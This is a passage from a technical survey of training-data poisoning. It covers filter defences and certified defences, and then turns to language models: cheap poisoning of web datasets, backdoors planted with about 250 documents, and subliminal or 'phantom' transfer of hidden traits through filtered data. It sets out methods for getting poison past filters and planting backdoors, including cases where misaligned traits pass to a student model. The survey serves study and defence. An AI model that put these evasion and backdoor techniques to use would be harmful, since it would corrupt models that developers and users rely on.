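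| Dataset | Without poison | Poison added | Under attack, filter fixed by clean data | Under attack, filter computed from mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (digits 1 and 7) | 1% | 30% | at most 4% (7%) | 40% |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 1% | 30% | at most 4% (10%) | 22% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 12% | 3% | 23% | – |

Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with at most 5% poison when the filter was computed from a mix of clean and poisoned data. IMDB was vulnerable even with the ideal filter. Each example records the counts of 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to the task, which gives an attacker many ways to poison the data without exceeding the filter's limits. Enron, a collection of emails for spam detection, was also easy to attack. Because the calculation needs clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare filters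 at the design stage, not to guarantee a deployed model.

### Poison designed to pass the filters

A year later, Koh and colleagues designed attacks to pass all five filters listed above. Each filter removed 5% of every class, and the attacker added 3% poison. The table gives the error against whichever filter limited the damage most:

| Dataset | Error before | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
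| Enron | 3% | 24% |
| IMDB | 12% | 29% |
| MNIST (all ten digits) | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these filters. Their new attacks put the poison (about 124 emails for 3% poison on Enron) in a few tight clusters. If six poisoned examples are identical, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter treats them as normal. A cluster can also create one of the data's main directions, which defeats the SVD filter. Fitting a whole cluster reduces a model's training loss more than fitting a single stray example, so clustered examples tend to have low loss. Koh and colleagues also proved that clustering need not weaken the attack. For two common types of two-class linear classifier, any effect that a set of poisoned examples can have within fixed convex limits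 can be matched by the same number of examples placed at just two points, one per class.

Clustering the poisoned examples does not get them past the centre and slab filters, because a few examples barely move a class average. The attack therefore searches for the most harmful examples within those filters' limits. The fastest version first chooses "decoy" weights that do badly on test data but still fit the clean training data fairly well. It then looks for examples that the filters accept and that lead training to those weights. The resulting model fits the poisoned examples, so they also pass the loss filter. This version took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on Enron, compared with 286 minutes for a gradient-based attack.

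The attacker in these tests knew the clean data, the test set and the training method. When the defender used a different loss or stopped training early, the loss filter reduced the damage considerably, but the other filters helped little. The poisoned emails were also just word counts, which need not form readable sentences, so a person might have noticed them.

### Clean reference sets and human inspection

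Filters of this kind assume that poison looks unusual, and many also require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. A defender who expects 10% poison and applies the spectral method to a clean class discards 15% of it. Other defences need a set of examples known to be clean. According to Han and colleagues, some need 100 examples, several need 1,000, and De-Pois uses a fifth of the training data by default, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10.

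Han and colleagues also write that such defences collapse once less than 1% of the reference set is poisoned. They cite Zeng and colleagues, whose abstract makes the same claim about five defences. The measurements behind it are more varied:

| Defence | Poison in reference set | Measure | Clean set | Contaminated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | poisoned examples found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
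| MNTD, which detects backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 99.92% | 62.78% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | attack success | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | attack success | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, which reweights mislabelled data | 20 of 100 | test accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

Only I-BAU was tested below 1% contamination. The frequency detector and MNTD failed at 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net lost nine points at 20%. These results show only that a little contamination can make some of these defences fail, and the amount needed varies widely.

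The other finding Han and colleagues cite, that annotators missed over 86% of poison that alters features, matches the original experiment. Zeng and colleagues made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% poison from a different attack, and gave each set to three professional annotators. The annotators missed about 8% of the poison when only the labels were wrong, 11% when the attack changed both labels and images, and over 86% when it changed only the images. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%. The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images, so for attacks that changed only the images, discarding everything they flagged would lower the poisoned share only from 10% to about 9.5%. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people may do better on larger photographs.

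Automatic selection was no safer. Zeng and colleagues used five outlier scores to pick the 1,000 most normal-looking images from a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Each score did worse than random choice against at least one attack. In the worst case, a score based on reconstructed class centres selected only poisoned images from the attacked class.

META-SIFT, a method from Zeng and colleagues, searches for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. If a stop sign with a sticker is labelled as a speed-limit sign, a model trained only on clean images should disagree with the label. The method learns a weight for each example and keeps those with the highest weights as the reference set. Zeng and colleagues report finding sets with no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks. The method assumes that most of the data is clean and that the poisoned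 examples differ enough from it to raise the loss.

SAGE, Han and colleagues' method, needs only a small reference set, but some of its examples must be confirmed poison. It compares each training image with the verified ones in the feature space of a separately trained network. The estimated probability that an image is poisoned is

Σ exp(τ·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σ exp(τ·sⱼ),

where sⱼ is its similarity to verified example j, gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and τ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. With τ = 10, a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and of 0.5 and 0.4 to two clean ones gives 98%. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images and no trigger, SAGE found at least 480 of them and discarded less than 2% of the training data, so it lost at most about 520 clean images. The method does not solve the problem of confirming the first poisoned examples, which is hardest for the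 attacks that annotators miss.

### Tests on regression and malware detection in 2026

Regression models predict numbers instead of classes, such as the wear on an aircraft engine. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that balances damage to the model against the risk of detection. It uses more poisoned examples and changes each one less. Poisoning many examples is realistic when many sensors come from one supplier and share a security flaw. The attacker did not know which defence was in use, but the poisoned examples still passed the existing filters. Some filters left the model less accurate than using no filter.

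Most of these filters also need to know what share of the data is poisoned, and a wrong estimate can hurt the model whether or not there is any poison. BayesClean, proposed as an alternative, judges each example by how far it lies from the model's prediction relative to the model's uncertainty there. A deviation of 2 is suspicious where the standard deviation is 0.5 but ordinary where it is 2. BayesClean improved on earlier defences when the attack was stealthy and the amount of poison was substantial.

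In malware detection, developers often take their training labels from antivirus programs. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, attacked these labels. An antivirus program may recognise a malicious file by a few specific bytes. The attack finds those bytes by binary search, overwriting part of the file and submitting it for scanning at each step. Changing them makes the antivirus program label the file harmless, though the input to a learned detector is almost the same. Adding such bytes to harmless software makes the antivirus program label it malicious.

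Yang and colleagues simulated a labelling service with 13 antivirus programs and trained eight detectors on its labels. When poisoned files made up 0.06% of the training data per target, the detectors misclassified 92.08% of the 60 target files on average, while their overall performance hardly changed. With the best of six defences, the attack's success rate was still 82.14%. The poisoned files are close copies of real software with wrong labels, so a filter based on how files look has little to detect. The attacker also doesn't need access to the training data, because dataset builders collect the files from the service themselves.

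In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) conclude that filters are effective against many backdoors that combine wrong labels with a fixed, visible patch. Triggers that differ from image to image are much harder to filter out. If an attacker changes the weights of a finished model, the training data may contain no trace of the attack.

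### Backdoors and natural features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter can detect backdoors in general, because a backdoor is a feature that predicts a label, and natural data is full of such features. Suppose 1% of the images in a road-sign dataset show a yellow sticker, and all of them are labelled "speed limit". An attacker may have put stickers on stop signs and changed their labels. The sign's shape then reveals the attack, but only to someone who already knows that shape should decide the label. If the stickers are on real speed-limit signs, they may come from an attacker or from a town that marks its signs this way. The training set is the same in both cases, so any filter will make the same decision in both and be wrong in one.

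Every working filter therefore depends on an assumption about how poison differs from natural data. The spectral method assumes a large gap between poisoned and natural examples in feature space. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Roughly, a feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly improves the model's predictions on other examples that contain it. Their detector has a theoretical guarantee under this assumption and worked in their experiments. An attacker could try to evade it with a weaker backdoor, but that backdoor might work less often. A strong natural feature could also cause a false alarm.

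### The cost of removing clean data

A filter that removes 5% of a dataset with 3% added poison discards about 2% of the clean data even if it catches every poisoned example. If it catches none, all the data it removes is clean. Filters can also remove far more data. In Han and colleagues' tests of defences against backdoors, only one competing method had a clearly lower attack success rate than SAGE, and it discarded so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

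The loss falls more heavily on some kinds of examples than on others. In the spectral example, the two images at (5, 0) could instead be stop signs photographed in snow, and the method would still give them the same scores and remove them. Suppose such images make up 100 of the 5,000 in a class. A filter that removes the most unusual 5% discards 250 images, which could include all 100. Even if the new model then misclassified every snowy stop sign, its accuracy on the class would fall by only two percentage points. Steinhardt and colleagues' assumption that clean outliers hardly matter may therefore hold for the average loss but fail badly for a small group. Defenders can check by comparing the share of each group that the filter removed, but only for groups they have thought to label.

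## Certificates against poisoned training data

A defender can limit how much any single training example influences a prediction, instead of filtering out the poison. This method certifies that a given prediction would stay the same if up to r training examples were changed in any way. Steinhardt and colleagues' bound for filters limits only the average loss.

### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train many models on separate parts of the data:

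1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on the example itself. For images, they add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by the number of models. The remainder decides which part the example joins.
3. Train one model on each part.
4. For a new input, return the class with the most votes. A fixed order of the classes settles ties.

Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 140 votes for class A, 90 for B and 20 for other classes, and A wins ties. An example that an attacker inserts or removes belongs to one part, so it can change one model and therefore one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. After r insertions or removals, A has at least 140 − r votes and B has at most 90 + r, so the prediction is safe as long as

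140 − r ≥ 90 + r, which means r ≤ 25.

At r = 25 both classes have 115 votes and A wins the tie. If B won ties, the limit would be 24. Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may hash to a different part. The certificate therefore covers only 12 altered examples.

The hash that assigns each example to a part must not depend on the other examples. If examples were assigned by their position in a list, inserting one at the top could move all the others into different parts. Training on an unchanged part must also produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. An attacker can easily choose which part a poisoned image joins by adjusting a few pixels, but this does not weaken the guarantee, because the calculation already assumes that every poisoned example reaches a different model.

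The defender does not need a clean copy of the data. If the votes above come from a training set that already contains up to 25 inserted examples, the same calculation proves that the clean set would have given the same answer.

### The accuracy lost by dividing the data

No certificate can exceed half the number of models, so large certificates need many models, each of which then sees little data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi found:

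| Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Insertions or removals that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong for more than half the test images even without poison. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples. On MNIST, 3,000 models trained on 20 images each reached 93.4% clean accuracy, and predictions for half the test images were certified against up to 509 insertions or removals, equal to 0.85% of the training set.

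### Finite aggregation

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtain larger certificates with the same amount of data per model. They divide the data into k·d parts and train k·d models, using each part to train d of them. Each example therefore influences d models, while each model still trains on about 1/k of the data.

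The gain comes from checking how those d models vote. Suppose an example reaches 16 models, of which nine vote for A, six for B and one for another class. At worst, the attack makes all 16 vote for B. Each of the nine votes that switch from A cuts A's lead over B by two, and the one that switches from the other class cuts it by one, for a total of 19. Partition aggregation in effect uses the full 32, two for each model. The certificate adds up these worst-case reductions for the r parts where they are largest.

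The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against insertions and removals:

| Method | Share of data per model | Models | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | 1/50 | 50 | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Finite aggregation | 1/50 | 1,600 | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Partition aggregation | 1/250 | 250 | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite aggregation | 1/250 | 4,000 | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

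Clean accuracy is almost the same for the two methods, but the improvement requires training 16 or 32 times as many models. The zeros arise because neither method can certify more than 25 changes when each model is trained on a fiftieth of the data. The figures for 50 changes are less impressive given that a classifier that always predicts "cat" would reach 10%.

These percentages are calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for each test image. A real attacker has to poison the data once for all of them, so accuracy over the whole test set may fall less. For a single change, Wang and colleagues calculated that partition aggregation with 50 models certifies 67.9% of images individually, while accuracy over the whole test set cannot fall below 68.8%. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) solves an integer optimisation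 problem to compute the largest number of predictions that one poisoning can change together.

### Bagging

In partition aggregation, more models always means less data for each. *Bagging* removes this link by training each model on a "bag" of b examples drawn at random, with replacement, from all n. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a certificate from the share of bags that contain no poison. If an attacker alters r examples, this share is

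(1 − r/n)ᵇ.

If an attacker alters 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training images, 84.6% of bags of 100 images contain none of the altered images. The attack can therefore move at most 15.4 percentage points of the vote from the leading class to the runner-up, so it cannot change a prediction with a lead of more than 30.8 points. Jia and colleagues used this method to certify 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 poisoned examples. They also proved that no larger certificate is possible without further knowledge of the training algorithm.

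With bagging, an altered example counts as one change rather than two, and the training algorithm may be random. But there are too many possible bags to train a model on each, so Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models and estimated the vote shares from them. The probability that any of their 10,000 test images receives a false certificate is at most 0.1%. Wang and colleagues object that a system in use has no fixed number of inputs, so the risk of a false certificate grows with each new input.

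Wang and colleagues also report that random selection certifies less than 40% of CIFAR-10 images against ten poisoned examples, compared with 46% for partition aggregation. This comparison is fair if the examples are inserted. If they are altered, partition aggregation counts them as 20 changes, for which it certifies only 34% of images, so its advantage may disappear.

Jia and colleagues greatly improved their CIFAR-10 results by training on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. With these features, the certificate applies only if nobody poisoned ImageNet or the pretrained network.

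### Random labels

An attacker who can change labels but not images is easier to resist. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, apply smoothing to the training labels. In a task with two classes, they imagine flipping each label with probability q, training a classifier and recording its prediction, over and over. If a share p of these classifiers gives the same answer, that answer is safe against r flipped labels as long as

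r ≤ ln( 1 / (4p(1 − p)) ) / ( 2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q) ).

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.92, so the formula does not certify even one flip. A unanimous vote of 100,000 trained classifiers would certify only two flips, because it shows only that p is at least 0.99993. To certify 100 flips, 1 − p has to be below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴, which no feasible amount of sampling can establish. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same p, but certifying 100 would still require a p too close to 1 to establish by sampling.

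Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used a linear classifier, fitted by least squares to features learned without the labels. It computes a weighted sum of the training labels, α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + …, where each yᵢ is 0 or 1, and predicts class 1 if the sum is at least 1/2. When the labels are random, the Chernoff bound limits the probability that the sum falls on the other side of 1/2. This gives values of p so close to 1 that calculating them required special high-precision software. The method doesn't require training any extra classifiers, and its certificate has no failure probability.

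On the Dogfish dataset, which has 1,800 training photographs, Rosenfeld and colleagues could change an undefended model's prediction for more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels per image. Their own classifier is certifiably correct for 81.3% of the test images against the same number of flips. On CIFAR-10, its predictions for half the test images withstood 175 flips.

Levine and Feizi later did better against label attacks with a version of partition aggregation in which every model can use features learned from all the images without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 392 label flips. The same number of models reached 44.5% when each could use only its own 50 images. Most of the accuracy lost in ordinary partition aggregation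 therefore comes from treating the images as untrusted, which limits each model to its own share of them.

### Noise against backdoor triggers

A partition certificate can also cover an input that contains a trigger. For a stop sign with a yellow sticker, it proves that models trained on clean data would have given the same answer for the sign with the sticker. It does not prove that the answer would stay the same if the sticker were removed.

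Weber and colleagues addressed both changes together in *RAB* (2020). Their method adds Gaussian noise to every training image and to the test image, trains a model on the noisy data, and repeats this many times to obtain a vote. The certificate is the Gaussian smoothing radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p), but the distance now covers the whole training set. If a trigger of l2 length t appears in m training images and in the test image, the total length of the change is

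t·√(m + 1).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. For t = 0.5, this covers four poisoned training images. Covering 99 would require a radius of 5 and therefore σ = 2.15, which is more than twice the range of a pixel value. Levine and Feizi note that the largest certificate reported for MNIST-1-7 was 2, for a training set of 13,007 images. The guarantee also holds only if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged.

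In tests against actual backdoor attacks, *RAB* reports around 40% empirical (not certified) accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for triggered inputs that fooled an ordinary model.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine the noise with bagging, so that each model is trained on only a small part of the poisoned data. Suppose 260 of the 13,007 MNIST-1-7 images contain a trigger of length 1. A bag of 50 images then contains one of them on average. For a bag with one poisoned image, the noise has to hide a change of length √2 ≈ 1.4, compared with √261 ≈ 16.2 for the full training set. The certificate averages the possible damage over every number of poisoned images a bag may contain.

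For triggers of length 1 on MNIST-1-7, Rose and Oprea found that *RAB* certifies no test images once 0.5% of the training images are poisoned, while their method still certifies over 45% at 2%. This improves on *RAB* but is not yet useful, because a classifier that always gives the same digit would be right for about half of these images and immune to any poison. A trigger of length 1 is also very small, equal to turning a single pixel from black to white.

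When they allowed changes of length 2 in MNIST training images but no trigger in the test image, adding noise gave barely larger certificates than bagging alone. They also had to train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Guarantees from differential privacy

*Differential privacy* was designed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset, by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. A random training procedure M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

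P( M(D) is in S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) is in S ) + δ.

Ma and colleagues showed in 2019 that differential privacy also limits poisoning. In the simplest case, δ = 0, each changed example can multiply the expected error rate by at most e^ε, so r changed examples can multiply it by at most e^(rε). With ε = 0.3 and an error rate of 3% on clean data, the limit is 13% after five changes and 60% after ten. After twelve it exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

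Jia and colleagues tested the guarantee from differentially private training on MNIST-1-7 with ε = 0.3 and a small δ. At 50 poisoned examples, its certified accuracy was zero, compared with 96.95% for bagging. The guarantee is also an average over the random noise in training, so it does not certify any single prediction. Rose and Oprea cite later work that extends the approach to individual predictions and improves the analysis of several changes at once. The guarantee is attractive because an organisation that already trains its models privately can claim it without changing anything.

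### Following the poison through training

FullCert (2024) and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) analyse an ordinary training run, whereas the methods above change how the model is trained or how it predicts. At every training step, the two papers compute an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could take after an allowed change to the data. If all the weights in the final intervals give the same prediction for an input, no allowed change to the data can alter it.

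The intervals widen quickly for the same reason as in interval bound propagation. Take a model that predicts w·x and two training examples, both with x = 1 and a target of 1. An attacker may change one target by up to 0.5, so the average target t lies between 0.75 and 1.25. Training starts at w = 0 and repeats the update

w ← w − 0.5·(w − t).

The weight w appears twice, and plain intervals treat the two appearances as unrelated:

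| Updates | True width of the range of w | Width according to the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 28.3 |

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this loss by writing poisoning, training and testing as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training example records whether the attacker altered it, and the number of altered examples may not exceed the attacker's budget. Equations describe every gradient and weight update, and further yes-or-no variables record the final model's predictions on the test examples. The solver then searches for the poison that causes the most errors. Any solution it finds is a working attack, and the solver's upper limit on the number of errors is a certificate. If the best attack found causes as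 many errors as the upper limit, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still valid.

The experiments used linear models only:

| Dataset | Training examples | Input features |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (two kinds of flower) | 80 | 4 |
| Halfmoons (artificial points in two classes) | 100 | 9 |
| Diabetes (progress of the disease) | 320 | 10 |

On Halfmoons, the solver reached exact answers within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. Retraining on every possible combination of flips can handle up to about four, so the solver improves little on brute force there. But brute force is impossible if the attacker can change the inputs, because there are infinitely many possible changes. Earlier interval-based methods certified 0% accuracy in all these settings, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets, in which each example has a large influence.

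The certificates also hold only for fixed starting weights and a fixed training order, so training the same model again with another seed requires a new certificate.

### The poison budget

Like other certificates, a certificate against poisoning does not show that an answer is right, only that the poison did not decide it.

The budget r is also an assumption that a defender cannot check using the votes. If one supplier provided half the training data, a certificate for 25 examples offers no protection against that supplier. The defender has to use outside knowledge, such as who contributed which examples, to estimate how many an attacker could have controlled.

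Collecting more data does not help if the attacker controls a fixed share of it. Let s be the poisoned share of n examples. Partition aggregation can certify at most half as many insertions as it has models, so it needs at least 2sn models. Each of them then trains on at most

n / (2sn) = 1/(2s)

examples, however large n is. If 1% of the data is poisoned, the share that was enough to ruin SpamBayes, this limit is 50 examples. Finite aggregation has the same limit, and bagging allows bags of at most 68. For a billion examples with 0.1% poison, partition aggregation would need two million models, each trained on 500 examples. That may be enough to recognise handwritten digits, but 200 images per model already reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 56%.

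## Filtering the training data of language models

Most filters compare a training example with others that have the same label. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token of web text (pretraining), which has no labels. Anyone can publish web text, usually without proving who they are, and there is far too much of it for people to check. A model with 13 billion weights, small by current standards, needs about 260 billion training tokens, which would take one person about 1,500 years to read without a break. Developers then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of questions and answers, which often come from contractors or other language models.

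### How outsiders can alter web datasets

Publishers of large image collections often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the images. Users who download the images later get whatever the owner of each address is showing by then. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that many of these addresses belonged to expired domains that anyone could buy. They calculated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, would have cost about $60.

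Text collections often include copies of Wikipedia made on a predictable schedule, so a malicious edit can be copied even if editors soon undo it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset, according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

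One remedy is to publish each file's web address with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. DataComp, a later collection of 12.8 billion image–text pairs, includes such hashes. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since it was collected, so a file that was already poisoned passes the check. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized copy of the same picture.

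### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the model with 13 billion weights, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, but they found that 250 were enough for the attack to work.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights and usually about 20 training tokens per weight. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, which were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents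 worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest and only 0.00016% for the largest.

In other tests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

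This makes it harder to use defences that depend on the share of data that is poisoned. When 0.00016% of the data is poisoned, the proof behind spectral filtering requires clean and poisoned features to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart, compared with 24 at 1%. A vote-based certificate against 250 inserted documents would need at least 500 models, each trained on at most a five-hundredth of the data.

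However, the small constant number also makes the attack easier to stop with a filter that can recognise the poison. Removing 150 of the 250 documents would leave 100, which was too few in these tests. A classifier that caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones would leave two or three of the 250. It would also discard about 155,000 of 155 million clean documents, which hardly matters if nobody has to check them by hand. An attacker would have to plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past this classifier.

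The experiments tested only a few simple behaviours, in models with up to 13 billion weights. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. More complex behaviour may require more poisoned data.

### What later training did to the backdoors

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

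Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers worked much faster. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. On Pythia-6.9B, an open model, 2,000 examples brought it close to zero. But these examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training similarly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which counters a backdoor that makes it comply with them, but a defender may have no suitable examples for other planted behaviours.

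Earlier evidence is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which pretraining backdoors that made models output gibberish survived fine-tuning, but jailbreak backdoors mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, particularly in larger models.

### Subliminal learning

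Gibberish documents look odd, but training data can also pass on a trait without any visible sign of it, as Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call this *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that was not a correctly formatted list, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano), on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

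Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it generated, but the student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In another test, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. A filter removed 56% of them, including every wrong answer and anything a language model rated as suspicious, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

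The trait passed on reliably only if teacher and student started from the same weights or from closely matched models. It did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. It did between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share the same starting weights. Showing GPT-4.1 nano the number lists in a prompt, without training it on them, had no effect. These results suggest that the lists did not contain hidden references to owls, since other models should have been able to pick those up.

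Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, if both start from the same weights. A linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why. Suppose learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by (0.3, 0.1):

1. On an unrelated input (1, 2), the teacher's output is now 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 higher than the student's.
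2. To close this gap, a gradient step moves the student's weights in the direction 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1).
3. The inner product of this direction with the teacher's change is 0.5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.25. It is positive, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction.

For any other input, the inner product is the square of the gap between the two outputs, so it is never negative. But if the student's first weight had started 1 higher than the teacher's, the student's output would be 0.5 too high, the step would reverse direction, and the inner product would be −0.25.

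The theorem does not predict how strong the effect will be after many steps, or explain why Qwen passed on a preference for cats and for eagles but not for kangaroos.

### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blame the training method. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

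W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA.

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in open models was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. For example, Qwen named the wolf 8.9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

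The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The rank-32 model was trained with Qwen's usual system prompt, and without that prompt it named the wolf only 12.9% of the time.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. OpenAI's models showed the effect most reliably, but OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA is responsible there. The proof by Cloud and colleagues does not involve LoRA. They also found subliminal learning in a small network for handwritten digits. The student saw only random inputs and copied only extra outputs that did not stand for any digit, yet it learned to recognise digits. Nief and colleagues do show that the channel is unreliable for an attacker who cannot control how the victim trains and uses the model.

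### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar effect with ordinary text, and it also worked between different families of models. A teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, wrote short answers to everyday instructions. The researchers then removed every answer that a keyword search or a language model connected with the preference, which left what looked like training data for brevity. Student models from OpenAI, Google and other developers still picked up the preference, whereas students trained on the same kind of data from a neutral teacher almost never named the target of that preference.

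Draganov and colleagues report that the attack survived eleven data-level defences, including a control that only removed 10% of the examples at random. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini, after training on the filtered data, named the target when asked for its favourite country, leader or religion. It leaves out weaker versions of the word-count and judge defences. Isolation forest is another method for finding outliers.

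| Defence | United Kingdom | Stalin | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 36% | 59% | 78% | 66% |
| Word counts compared with clean data | 34% | 57% | 84% | 68% |
| Language-model judge, told about the attack | 32% | 55% | 68% | 46% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 52% | 22% | 24% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison itself | 36% | 0% | 56% | 34% |
| Isolation forest | 32% | 76% | 68% | 50% |
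| Activation clustering | 30% | 49% | 64% | 56% |
| SPECTRE | 36% | 57% | 82% | 56% |
| Spectral signatures | 36% | 65% | 78% | 72% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so a difference of ten points can easily be due to chance. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from the judge and paraphrasing marginal, but on this model, paraphrasing cut three of the four rates by half or more. Paraphrasing had a weaker effect on the larger GPT-4.1 for most targets.

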